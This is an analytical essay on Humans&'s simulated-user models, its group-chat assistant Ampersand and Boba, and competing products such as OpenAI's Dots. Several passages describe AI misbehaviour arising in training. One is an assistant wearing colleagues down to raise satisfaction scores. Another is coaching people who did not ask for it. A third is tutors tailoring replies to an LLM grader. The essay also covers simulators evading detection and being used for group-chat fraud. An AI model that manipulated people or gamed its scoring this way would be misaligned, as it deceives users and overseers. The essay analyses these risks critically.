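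The index was disputed in October 2026, and its design gives grounds for disagreement. It combines behaviour and ratings into a single number, so the result depends on how much each one counts. Two simulators could have the same index even if one is too polite and the other gives up too early. The human data also come from customers dealing with one agent about a defined request. A simulator built for group chat could do poorly on such tasks and still be good at simulating three students arguing about a presentation, or the reverse. The index is useful evidence about one-to-one service work, but no score would settle whether Persimmon is a good model of a team.

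OSim shows how quickly simulators can catch up with real users on a particular measure. With only 8 billion weights, it scored 93.2 on τ-bench for how well its reactions matched people's, while real users scored 93.5. Zhou and colleagues had not trained it on that test. In their main evaluation, it ranked first or joint first on 8 of the 23 tasks, more than any single leading general model, which is impressive for a small model. Other models did better on the remaining 15 tasks.

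*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a developer could not correct the results by adjusting them by a fixed amount. Agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English, and the gap was wider for older speakers. The simulated users were also the least accurate stand-ins for speakers of AAVE and Indian English. If Persimmon has the same fault, an assistant trained with it would understand some members of a team better than others, and tests using the same simulator might not reveal the problem.

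Google's shopping project includes a test that would suit Humans&. Its researchers recorded people talking to a good shopping assistant and a deliberately bad one. They trained a simulator only on the conversations with the good assistant, then had it talk to the bad one. A realistic simulator should show frustration, as the people did. A simulator used to train an assistant often has to respond to unfamiliar behaviour like this, because the assistant produces behaviour that no real user has seen.

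None of these measures replaces the test used by Suh and colleagues, who judged simulators by training assistants with them and then trying the assistants on real people. By that standard, the best evidence about Persimmon would be how well Ampersand, the collaborative model that Humans& released in October, works with real teams.

### From closed to open

In early October, a Humans& researcher said that the company would not commercialize its simulators because people could misuse them. In November, the company opened two versions, Persimmon Pro and Persimmon Ultra, to the public with safety filters.

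The tests show why there is a case for keeping them closed. A fraudster who writes like a helpful chatbot is easier to spot, and a model does well on the Multi-User Turing Test by not writing that way. It does well on the Trickle Test by letting information out slowly, which is also how a patient fraudster wins trust. Group simulation, which earlier chatbots were not designed for, adds another risk, because a victim who doubts one stranger may be reassured when three apparent colleagues join the chat, disagree a little and then agree. By the company's own measure, Ultra was much harder to detect than the first Persimmon, so the case for caution was stronger by November.

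Simulating particular people raises other problems. Simplify lists impersonation, privacy and manipulation among the likely grounds for a backlash. A manager with access to old messages could rehearse a pay negotiation against a simulated Ana, without her knowledge, and then assume that she has the same weak points as the simulation. In the conference talk *Towards a science of human simulation*, Althoff warns of "automated exclusion and misrepresentation". An organisation might decide that it no longer needs to ask people what they think, which would most harm the people whom simulators imitate least accurately.

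Althoff also sees benefits, including safety tests suited to individual users, better accessibility and a stronger voice for under-represented groups. The most immediate benefit of open access for developers is that they can test an assistant on a difficult group before real customers use it. Outsiders can also check the simulator themselves instead of relying on the company's scores. They can run the Multi-User Turing Test with human judges, try dialects the company may have overlooked, and find out whether Ultra has improved on 60.7% over 80 turns.

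Refusing access would also have prevented less harm than it appears. GPT-4.5 fooled most judges when given only instructions to play a character, and OSim was already available to anyone who wanted a simulator. Humans& had a commercial reason to change course too, since it had expensive chips to pay for and could hardly ignore the market for simulated consumers. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that Simile, a start-up whose AI "twins" let companies run surveys without asking real people, raised $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion.

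Safety filters address only part of the risk. They can block requests to imitate a named politician or to write a message asking for a bank password, but they are much less useful against a fake group chat in which every message is harmless on its own. In a training exercise, a simulated buyer might write "I used them last year, no complaints." Sending the same message to a real business under a false name is fraud, and a filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish the two uses. Checking who customers are and watching for accounts that send simulated messages to real people would help more, provided the models run on the company's own servers.

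Humans& could also have given approved researchers access first. That would have allowed most of the independent testing while keeping Ultra away from casual fraudsters, though it would have brought in little money and made smaller developers wait. The October promise and the November release are both defensible, but the filters only partly address the researcher's original objection.

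## Ampersand, the model trained to work with groups (October 2026)

Humans& announced Ampersand v0.1 on 20 October 2026, nine months after the company introduced itself. Ampersand is the language model behind the company's Boba assistant, and developers can also add it to their own group chats. Humans& trained Ampersand with the simulated people the company had built in Persimmon.

### Built on another company's model

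Humans& built Ampersand by further training GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download and adapt the weights of an open-weight model, although conditions may apply. The download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists a licence specific to that model.

Z.ai had taken a similar shortcut with GLM-5.3, which it released on 14 August. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 with much more post-training, which Z.ai said improved its performance on long coding and agent tasks. Ampersand therefore has at least three layers: a general base model, Z.ai's training for long technical jobs, and the training Humans& added for working with people.

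Press reports in January had described something more ambitious, a new foundation model architecture. A foundation model is a large general model that developers adapt to particular uses. Its architecture is the design of its network, such as how many layers it has and how each layer draws on earlier text. Post-training adjusts the numbers inside the network but normally keeps its architecture, so Ampersand v0.1 is not the new architecture.

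A developer can work on all the research areas in the company's January statement with an existing architecture. Starting with GLM-5.3 also saved Humans& the cost of teaching a model language, programming and general knowledge. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, GLM-5.2 can use a context of one million tokens, and GLM-5.3 has the same base. That is more than enough for the chat in our supplier search.

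The drawback is that Ampersand inherits habits that Z.ai trained into GLM-5.3 for other purposes. Training on long coding jobs rewards a model for continuing without human input, the kind of work Peng criticized Anthropic for celebrating. Competitors can also download GLM-5.3, so if Ampersand is better with groups, its advantage comes from the simulated people and the scoring, which are harder to copy than a choice of base model.

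### Practising on simulated projects

In a practice run, Persimmon simulates a group of people working toward a shared goal. The goal is open-ended, so there is no answer key. In the supplier search, for example, it might be a contract that all six colleagues will still support after the first delivery. Ampersand joins the group's conversation and can ask questions, make suggestions or let the group continue on its own.

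Simulated time then passes, up to several months in a single run. The simulation can jump from Tuesday to Thursday without running for two days. Training can therefore include events that would be unlikely to come up in an afternoon's chat, such as a colleague going on leave or a supplier changing its terms after everyone has agreed. An assistant that forgets in week one to ask about minimum orders can face the consequences in week three.

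Success depends on how things turn out for the simulated people, in line with the long-horizon training Humans& promised in January. But the developer still has to decide what counts as a good outcome when people want different things. Suppose a simulation produces two possible contracts and scores each person's satisfaction from 0 to 1.

| | Head of finance | Warehouse manager | Designer | Average | Lowest |
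|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| Contract B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.6 |

A developer who rewards the average score will train the assistant to prefer contract A, which makes the warehouse manager miserable. Rewarding the lowest score favours contract B. Rewarding the number of people who reach their goal could favour either contract, depending on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, three people reach their goal under B and two under A, but with a threshold of 0.8, two do under A and none under B. The scoring rule therefore determines how the assistant balances people's interests, which the founders had left open in January.

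Goals can also change during a project. If the assistant persuades the warehouse manager that one delivery a week is enough, the manager ends up satisfied and the search becomes easier. The assistant may have given good advice or worn the manager down, and a score based on satisfaction at the end would reward both. Scoring against the goals people started with would remove the reward for wearing them down, but it would also penalise the assistant when someone changes their mind for a good reason. I expect longer simulations to make this problem worse, since they give the assistant more time to influence what people want.

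### Adding Ampersand to a group chat

Most interfaces for developers assume a conversation between one user and one assistant. The software sends the user's message and the model returns a reply. For a group conversation, a developer has to label each message somehow and then discard the replies nobody needed.

Ampersand's interface is designed for groups. A developer who wanted to add it to the supplier chat would open one session for that conversation and pass on each new message with the sender's name. Ampersand can then use one tool to send a message or another to stay quiet. If it uses the first, the developer's software posts the message in the chat.

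The names matter because a sentence can mean different things depending on who writes it. "Two deliveries is fine" is a concession if the head of finance writes it and a requirement if the warehouse manager does.

Using a separate session for each conversation also keeps a private message like Ana's out of the team's chat, unless the developer connects the two sessions.

The model has to process a message before it can decide not to answer, so a busy chat uses a lot of computing power even if the assistant hardly speaks. The developer also needs a timer or some other event to start the model when nobody is writing. If the supplier's quote is three days late, for example, no new message arrives to prompt a decision.

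### Why staying quiet is hard

Chatbots get very little practice at staying silent, though most messages in a group chat are meant for somebody else. In ordinary training, every user message comes with a reply, and the model learns only which reply is best.

The assistant is also seldom needed, so even a low error rate can produce many interruptions. Suppose the six colleagues write 300 messages a day and would welcome the assistant's help after five of them. If it speaks all five times but also wrongly speaks after 3% of the other 295, it will post about nine unwanted messages. Nearly two-thirds of its messages would then be interruptions, even though it made the right choice 97% of the time.

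Some developers avoid the decision by using a timer. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an AI posing as a human participant checked the group chat about every 25 seconds and wrote something half the time, or roughly once every 50 seconds. It could post no more than three messages in a row before someone else wrote. Writing that often may be acceptable in a lively chat among strangers, but it would be far too often in an office.

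Others ask a model for a yes or no before it writes anything. The basic assistant in *ProMediate* (2025), a test of AI in group negotiations, uses one prompt to decide whether to join in and a second to write the message. This is easy to build, but the assistant has to decide before it has worked out what it would say, and whether an interruption is worthwhile usually depends on that. Ampersand can take what it would say into account when it chooses between sending a message and staying quiet.

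*Humanlike Multi-user Agent (HUMA)* (Jacniacki and Carmona Serrat, 2025) describes a more elaborate system for hosting online communities. Each time something happens in the chat, its Router component picks a strategy, such as "Keep Silent". The Action Agent carries out that strategy, and a third component is called Reflection. The system also imitates the time a person takes to type and can handle a new message that arrives before it has finished.

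In a test of HUMA, 97 participants in four-person chats played assigned roles in a community for AI-generated art, with either HUMA or a human as the community manager. Afterwards they guessed whether their manager was human and rated the experience. Guesses were close to chance in both groups, and ratings of the manager's effectiveness, its social presence and the participants' own engagement differed only slightly between the groups.

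Participants' reasons for their guesses didn't help them guess correctly. Of the participants, 34% mentioned the speed or consistency of replies, 28% the choice of words, and 23% empathy. Those who took perfect grammar as a sign of AI were as likely to be judging a human as an AI.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to behave acceptably in a group. But we can't tell how much the silence contributed, because HUMA also had realistic delays and typing indicators, and the study did not test these features separately. Jacniacki and Carmona Serrat suggest that all three made the AI harder to spot. Being hard to spot is also the wrong goal for an office assistant, because colleagues should know it is an AI. The sessions were short, so the study did not show how people would feel about the host after three weeks.

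### Relevant, but too early

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) gives a better idea of when people want an AI to speak. In the study, 89 people chatted in groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes, either to plan a trip or an event or to discuss a research topic. The participants then wrote factual messages that would have helped, such as a list of cheaper restaurants, and marked where in the conversation each one belonged.

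For each of the 384 messages, every member of the group could choose an ideal moment and a wider acceptable window, or say that the message should not appear. Members rejected a message in 44 of 1,091 judgements. The typical window was about six turns long. All members agreed on the ideal moment for 30% of messages, but for 77% they all found at least one moment acceptable.

The researchers then gave the same messages to 15 models, in 28 configurations, and asked them to decide when to post. In the live version, a model saw one turn at a time and could not take back a decision to speak. The last column of the table covers only the messages with a window everyone shared.

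| | Matched someone's ideal moment | Within someone's window | Within everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Outsiders deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

Models could recognise a good moment once they had seen the whole conversation, but when deciding live they usually spoke too soon. They posted before anybody's window had opened in 46.4% of cases, and after every window had closed in only 1.0%. On average they spoke about 27% of the way through the conversation, while the participants preferred about halfway.

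The models' written reasoning suggests why. They argued that the message was relevant to the discussion in 92.8% of their justifications for speaking, and considered whether a later moment might be better in only 0.14%. In the supplier search, a model like this might post a comparison of delivery schedules as soon as somebody mentioned lorries, while the group was still arguing about whether it needed a new supplier.

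People find this difficult too. The outsiders in the table were recruits who had not taken part in the conversations, and 39.7% of their choices were premature. Their lead over the models is small and may be due to chance, since they made only 192 choices and the margin of error is about six points either way. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, did better than the outsiders, matching an ideal moment 32.8% of the time.

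The participants also had an advantage because they chose their moments with hindsight. Nobody posted the messages during the real conversations, so Wang and colleagues cannot say whether an early message would have done any harm. It might have helped by shortening an argument. Their test covers only a single message in a short chat, so it does not measure how people's patience changes when the assistant interrupts several times in a week.

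Training on whole projects could help with this. If a model sends the same message on Monday in one simulation and on Thursday in another, it can learn that waiting sometimes leads to a better result. But if the simulated people thanked the assistant every time, it would learn to interrupt. Running Ampersand on the conversations collected by Wang and colleagues would be a useful check, because real participants made the judgements in them.

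### Tests against Claude Fable

Humans& measured how often simulated users reached their goals with Ampersand and compared the results with those for other models, including Claude Fable, Anthropic's leading model. This measure is closer to the product's purpose than a test of isolated replies, because an assistant can write good summaries and still leave the team without a supplier.

But if Persimmon simulates the people in both training and the test, Ampersand was trained extensively on their habits, which are new to Fable. A fairer comparison would use another company's simulator or real teams.

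Fable scored higher than Ampersand on another evaluation, called Teamwork. The result is awkward for Humans&, whose main claim is that general models are poor at working with groups. It doesn't refute the claim, because a general model may reason well about a team's problem and still be tiresome in the team's chat. But specialised training has not made Ampersand better than Fable at everything to do with collaboration, so a buyer would have reason to try both.

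Humans& also found that Ampersand coached people who did not want coaching. For example, a buyer might ask when the supplier is free for a call and get advice on how to run it. Rewarding the model for helping people reach their goals could easily produce this habit, because advice scores well if it helps a simulated buyer get a better deal. Real colleagues can mute an assistant that annoys them, but annoying a simulated buyer doesn't lower the score unless the buyer stops listening.

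One remedy is to penalize the model for each piece of unwanted advice, but too high a penalty would train it to keep quiet when the buyer is about to make an expensive mistake.

### Ampersand Tutor

At the end of October, Humans& introduced Ampersand Tutor, a version for teaching. Tutoring involves only one student, so it can't test whether a model understands a group. But a tutor faces a similar choice about when to step in, and an outside test of that choice already existed.

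*TutorMoments* (2026), released in August by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses transcripts of real one-to-one maths lessons from an American tutoring programme. Experienced maths teachers marked the points where the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier to start and pushing the student to do more of the thinking. The test replays a lesson up to one of those points and has a language model take over as the tutor.

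Suppose a student has to find three-quarters of 24 and writes "I don't get it." A tutor could ask what one quarter of 24 is, which breaks the problem into easier steps. If the student solved a similar problem a minute ago, it may be better to ask how they did that one. A chatbot trained to be helpful will tend to explain the whole method in both cases.

| | Plain prompt | Prompt that describes the criteria |
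|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.500 | – |
| Ampersand Tutor | 0.754 | 0.919 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.926 |

With a plain prompt, Ampersand Tutor scored about 50% higher than GLM-5.3. This is probably the clearest evidence that the company's training is useful, because Humans& started with GLM-5.3 and did not design the test. It also suggests that the training can improve both a model's knowledge of a subject and its judgement about when to hold back.

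In the second column, where the prompt described what the test measured, GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored 0.007 higher than Ampersand Tutor, a difference too small to matter much. The result suggests that a strong general model can already tutor in a way that scores well on the test, but doesn't do so unless asked. Much of what Humans& gained through training may therefore be better default behavior.

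Ampersand Tutor also improved by 0.165 when it got the description. If the training had fully taught it what good tutors do, the description should have made little difference.

A better default is still useful, because a parent who opens a tutoring app won't write a page of instructions on when to withhold help, and a student who wants the answer may ask the model not to withhold it. But a company that builds such an app can write those instructions once and include them in every conversation. To appeal to that company, a specialised model would have to be cheaper, or better in some way that a prompt can't achieve.

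Group work may be harder than teaching to fix with a prompt. Teachers have had a long time to work out when to help a student, and they can explain much of it. It would be harder to write down when an assistant should mention the warehouse manager's objection in front of the managing director. Training might have a larger advantage in group work, although the Teamwork result doesn't show this.

High scores on TutorMoments could also come partly from tailoring replies to the language model that grades them. When the prompt describes the grading criteria, the tutor might ask a question that looks like good teaching but leaves the student as confused as before. A human teacher would notice the confusion within minutes, and a test the following week would show it even more clearly.

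Simulated students allow the lesson to continue, but they introduce another source of error. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues point out in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* that researchers often use simulated students for both training and evaluation but have done little to measure their quality. They tested different ways of simulating students against real maths tutoring conversations. Simply telling a model to act like a student worked poorly. Further training worked much better, but the results were still limited.

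A student is hard to simulate well because the model can already do the maths. The simulated student has to make mistakes that a child would make, keep making them until the teaching corrects them, and remember the lesson the next week. If it understands fractions after any friendly explanation, the tutor will learn that any friendly explanation works. The company's two tests of Persimmon don't measure this ability.

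*TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests 11 leading models on published case studies of students with challenging behaviour and finds that they give only limited support suited to the individual case. Earlier tests mostly covered the intellectual side of tutoring, such as finding errors in maths. *TutorCaseBench* relies partly on a language model as judge, so it can't show whether a real student would calm down and return to the problem.

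## Boba, the first product, and its competitors (October to December 2026)

Humans& unveiled Boba on 22 October 2026, two days after announcing Ampersand, the model behind it. Boba is an assistant for private and group chats. It can set reminders, send calendar invitations, handle email, research things on the web and help a group make plans.

Other companies already sold assistants that did much of this. Tidy launched a version of its personal assistant for group chats in Apple's iMessage on 11 April 2026, according to hunted.space (2026). It could set reminders and make reservations. Wabi, from the founder of the companion chatbot Replika, opened to the public three days before Boba. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026) describes a shared assistant that can make a calendar or tracker inside a chat and help plan a trip. Shapes and Teamily also put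 AI in group chats. If Boba is better than these apps, it has to be because of how it deals with a group, such as when it speaks and whom it asks.

### A trip for four

Planning a holiday uses everything on Boba's list and goes wrong for the same reasons as the supplier search. In this invented example, Ines asks three friends, Karl, Dev and Ruth, if they want to go to Lisbon in March. They all reply that they would love to, but nobody suggests a date.

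A list of Lisbon restaurants would be relevant at this point, but no use to anyone. The group needs somebody to ask which weekends each person can manage, and a good assistant would do so once it was clear that none of the four was going to. It would then have to wait. Suppose each friend has a 70% chance of answering on any given day. The chance that all four have answered after d days is:

(1 − 0.3ᵈ)⁴

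That gives 24% after one day, 69% after two and 90% after three. But the formula holds only if the question is as easy to notice on the third day as on the first. In a busy chat it soon scrolls out of sight, and without a reminder the figure could easily stay at 24%. A private reminder to Karl, the only one who hasn't replied, would annoy fewer people than another message to the whole group.

After the friends settle on the second weekend of March, Dev privately tells the assistant that he can spend at most 300 euros. If it posts one cheap flat and two expensive ones, Dev has to argue for the cheap one in front of everybody. If it suddenly looks only for cheap flats, the others may guess why. The assistant would do better to ask all four for their limits in private and search below the lowest. Ruth, who gave a higher figure, might still work out that one of the other three is short of money,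 but not which one. In a chat between two people, the other person would know at once that it was Dev.

Web research turns up flights at 170 euros each and a flat at 480 euros for the weekend:

170 + 480 ÷ 4 = 290 euros each

Everyone agrees. Ruth's flight lands at eleven at night, so the assistant emails the owner to ask about late check-in. Then Karl drops out:

170 + 480 ÷ 3 = 330 euros each

Dev can no longer afford the trip, and only Dev and the assistant know that. The assistant can post the new price, ask the three who remain to confirm, and offer to look for a smaller flat. That message would be reasonable even if nobody had mentioned a limit, so it doesn't reveal that Dev has one. They choose a flat at 330 euros, which brings the cost to 280 euros each. Ines books it on her own card, the assistant sends calendar invitations, and a week later it reminds Dev and Ruth to pay her back.

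The arithmetic is trivial, and any recent model could do the research. The harder part is seeing that Karl's message has undone an agreement Dev made for a reason the others don't know.

### Whose approval counts

An assistant with one user can ask that user before it does anything important. In a group, an action may also affect people other than the one who approves it. Ines can approve a payment from her own card, but Dev and Ruth will each owe her a third of it.

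A sensible rule would let the assistant research freely and set a reminder when any member asks for one. The assistant would need a clear yes from each person before doing anything that costs them money or speaks for them to an outsider, and silence shouldn't count as a yes. One slow friend can hold up the booking while fares rise, so the group also needs a deadline, after which the others can go ahead without that person.

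The same difficulty applies to the messages themselves. Anuma makes Coco, an assistant that joins an iMessage or SMS group when somebody adds its phone number. Nobody has to download an app, which is convenient, but it means three of the four friends may never see the company's terms for handling their messages.

Tidy becomes active when somebody mentions it and stays active for a short time. It can also read messages sent while it is inactive, according to the maker's description in hunted.space's *Share personal assistant w/ friends in iMessage group chats*. This makes it more useful, because nobody has to repeat the plan so far, but it also means Tidy can read Ruth's messages even if she has never addressed it.

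Permission matters more when group messages are used for training. Humans& trains its model on the outcomes of long projects, so a record of a real trip, from the first message to the last repayment, would be valuable. Ines can agree to that use of her own messages, but she can't very well agree for Dev, whose remark about money is probably the most instructive part of the conversation.

### OpenAI bets on personal agents

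OpenAI had begun closing ChatGPT's group chats in July, three months before Boba appeared. The group chats did not use personal memory, but they could still expose private material. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Gruber (2025), adding somebody to an existing chat created a copy of that conversation for the group, and anyone in the group could share the invitation link. A user who had asked ChatGPT about money and then invited friends to plan a trip would have shared the earlier questions too, unless they started a new chat. Axios reported that only ChatGPT's replies counted towards usage limits, so people could talk among themselves as much as they liked.

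On 29 September, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that each belong to one person and keep working when that person is away. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post, explains that each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own computer in the cloud. It can work around the clock and connect to more than 4,000 apps. Its owner can reach it through ChatGPT, text message, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and can also speak to it.

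The first version of Dots for individuals required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people used them. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month according to Fortune, at no extra charge. OpenAI attributed this to gains in efficiency, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes the head of the project on the subject.

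A dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its user and learns how that user likes to work. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what it may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that the user bought a few weeks ago. The dot notices that the price has fallen by $300, checks whether the shop matches prices, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In the United States, users can also approve purchases through a feature called Wallet.

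This would help Ines greatly with the research. Her dot could watch fares overnight, compare them with her calendar and buy her ticket when she said yes. Boba would have to match the dot's range of connections and its very capable general model. But the dot works for Ines, so it could take Dev's limit into account only if Dev told her about it, which Dev was trying to avoid.

Some of OpenAI's examples involve groups. In one, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event its owner is organising and helps rearrange the shifts. The dot coordinates several people, but on the organiser's behalf. This may be all that many groups want, since one person often does most of the planning for a trip. It is less suitable when members disagree, because a dot that serves one member has no duty to give the others' preferences the same weight.

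Each of the four friends could have a dot. If every pair of dots talked directly, four people would need six connections and ten would need 45, while a shared assistant needs only one connection to each person. A common meeting place would reduce the number of connections, and OpenAI announced one, ChatGPT Space, on the same day as Dots. Holt (2026), in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*, describes it as a hub for both work projects and personal agents. But agents that represent different people also have to settle disagreements. In the simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, groups did worse with separate agents than with a single agent for everyone.

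Sharing is also cheaper. Tidy charges $10 a month for unlimited group chats, while four Plus subscriptions cost $80. This comparison overstates Tidy's price advantage, because Plus includes the rest of ChatGPT, and friends who already subscribe would pay nothing more for their dots.

Two planned features could narrow the gap. Keverenge reports that Dots will get their own email addresses, so users can copy them in on messages, and that OpenAI is working on help during live meetings. A dot that can write to everyone in an email thread would start to look like a group assistant, though it would work for only one member.

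### Agents for customers and for teams

Meta's agent, Muse, had by far the largest audience for which a figure is available. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within about six weeks. The figure doesn't show how many of them kept using Muse, but it is still a hard number for a start-up to compete with.

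Muse and Meta's Business Agent also learn from a company's conversations to answer its customers better. In *What Meta's business AI learns from a conversation*, Reynar (2026) points out that a changed order also has to reach the people who fill it. If a customer tells a bakery's assistant to make 30 cakes instead of 20, even a perfect reply doesn't help unless the baker finds out. Reynar has a product to promote, since he writes for this+that, which sells software for turning requests in messages into tasks with a named owner. But he is right that everyone who fills the order needs to know about the change, and this is the problem Humans& set out to solve.

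Workplace products came closer to a shared collaborator. Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026), published on the day Humans& unveiled Boba, describes an xAI agent that a whole team can use in xAI's own app and in Slack, where office workers already talk. Zelikman and He had left xAI to build the same basic arrangement, one agent for a whole team.

OpenAI offers organisations "specialist dots" as well as personal ones, and *Introducing dots* includes plans to bring them to Microsoft Agent 365. A specialist dot that handles invoices for a whole department serves many people, but it does a particular type of work rather than helping a group make a decision.

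Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira, approached coordination through a protocol for agents in team workflows. A protocol is a set of rules for how programs exchange information. It can let one agent hand a job to another in a form both can process, which matters when a company buys agents from several suppliers. It does not supply the judgement that Humans& tried to train. In the supplier search, a protocol could pass a higher minimum order from the purchasing agent to the warehouse agent, but it could not work out that the warehouse manager's consent no longer held. The same team could therefore find both Boba and Atlassian's protocol useful.

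The table compares Boba with products that individuals and groups of friends could choose. It includes ChatGPT's group chats, although OpenAI retired them, because they are the clearest example of a general chatbot with group features.

| | Who shares the conversation | What it remembers | Who takes the initiative | How long a task can run | Do AIs coordinate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boba | One person or a group | Each chat separately, if it uses Ampersand's standard sessions | Members or Boba, since Ampersand can choose to speak or stay quiet | Past the end of a chat, through reminders; Ampersand trained on projects lasting months | One assistant serves the group |
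| Dots | One person and their dot | ChatGPT memory and the owner's working habits | The owner or the dot | Indefinitely, including overnight | Separate personal agents, with Space as a shared hub |
| ChatGPT group chats (retired) | The user and up to 20 guests | The thread, but no personal or new memories | Members, or ChatGPT in response to their messages | One reply at a time | One assistant served the group |
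| Tidy | An iMessage group | Messages between mentions remain available | Members, by mentioning it | A short period after each mention, plus reminders | One assistant serves the group |
| Wabi | People invited to a chat about an activity | Calendars and trackers made in the chat | Members, who set up the chat and its tools | As long as the group uses the tools | One assistant serves the group |

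Boba's entry for task length needs some caution. Training on simulated projects that last months prepares a model for long collaboration, but it doesn't show that the product can keep track of a real plan for that long. The case for long-running work is stronger for dots, since each has its own computer. But watching an internet bill for a year is easier than spending a month helping four friends agree, because people change their minds.

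### What the model adds and what the app adds

Most of the differences in the table come from the app. Each company decides whether its app lets a second person join a conversation, saves a note afterwards or connects to a calendar, and any competent model can work within those choices.

The app's design can also remove the need for a model to judge when to speak. Tidy waits for somebody to mention it, so it will rarely interrupt. But if all four friends forget about the trip, nobody will mention Tidy, and it won't prompt them unless somebody has set a reminder. An assistant that can start a conversation could save the trip, but it needs a much better model to avoid pestering people every day.

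The model matters most in the middle of the Lisbon example. An app's settings can't work out that Karl's withdrawal affects Dev, or find a way to bring up the price without mentioning Dev's limit. Humans& trained Ampersand for these decisions, but Claude Fable scored higher on the Teamwork test, which shows that a general model can be good at them too.

An assistant in a messaging app that people already use can get more use than Boba even if it is somewhat worse, and neither the model nor the app's design secures that access. In June, the assistant Poke became the first AI agent from an outside company to be officially available in Apple's Messages, AppleInsider (2026) reported. It used a service that Apple had designed for companies to reach their customers. OpenAI's dots arrived in iMessage and in RCS, the messaging standard on Android phones, at the end of October. Pro subscribers could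 text their dots, send photos and voice messages, and receive updates that they hadn't asked for (Priyadarshini, 2026).

To separate these causes fairly, researchers could put Ampersand and a general model into the same group-chat app, give the general model careful written instructions about when to speak, and randomly assign real groups to one model or the other. They could then repeat the test in an app where the assistant speaks only when somebody mentions it. If Ampersand did better only in the first app, its advantage would be its timing. If the models did equally well in both apps, groups would have little reason to prefer either one.

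If 60% of trips get booked with the general model and 75% with Ampersand, the test would need about 150 groups for each combination of model and app, or 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than most product reviews could manage, but a company with a popular app could run it. Outsiders could run a smaller version, because Humans& lets developers add Ampersand to their own chats.

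### The case for each approach

According to Roko's Basilisk's summary, Humans& argues that a model built for coordination is fundamentally different from a general model with memory and agent features added. The best support for this is that it's hard to explain in a prompt how long to wait for Karl, or when a joke about money is really an objection. A model may learn such things better from thousands of projects that went well or badly. Humans& also can't drop the problem as easily as OpenAI dropped group chats.

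However, some arguments that seem to favour Boba apply to any shared assistant. A single assistant can take input from everyone, is meant to serve each member equally and doesn't have to negotiate with copies of itself, but this would be just as true if it ran on GPT-6 Astra. To favour Boba specifically, Humans& also has to make the much narrower claim that Ampersand behaves better as a shared assistant than a general model with good instructions.

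The first argument for a general model is that much of the work is not social. In the Lisbon example, the assistant has to search for flights, read booking conditions, write to a flat owner and calculate costs correctly. A mistake in any of these could ruin the weekend, even if the assistant had handled Dev tactfully. General models also improve quickly, and their makers pay for the improvements. Ampersand v0.1 began as GLM-5.3, so Humans& would have to repeat much of its training on a newer model to keep up, while an app that pays to use the best available model can switch in an afternoon.

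Businesses also have reason to wait because similar features may appear in tools they already pay for, as Roko's Basilisk pointed out in March. This was happening by December, when Dots were on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise unless an administrator objected, and teams could reach them in Slack. A manager who wanted to try Boba as well would have to justify giving another supplier access to the company's messages.

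Friends planning a trip have fewer such obstacles, and they can try a free app like Wabi the same evening. I think the shared assistant is the better design for them, because the information that decides a trip is spread across several people and some of it is private. It is less clear whether the assistant should run on a specialised model. Ampersand's advantage in handling Dev and Karl would have to outweigh anything it lost on flights and flats. People who had planned one trip with each kind of model would be best placed to notice whether it did.
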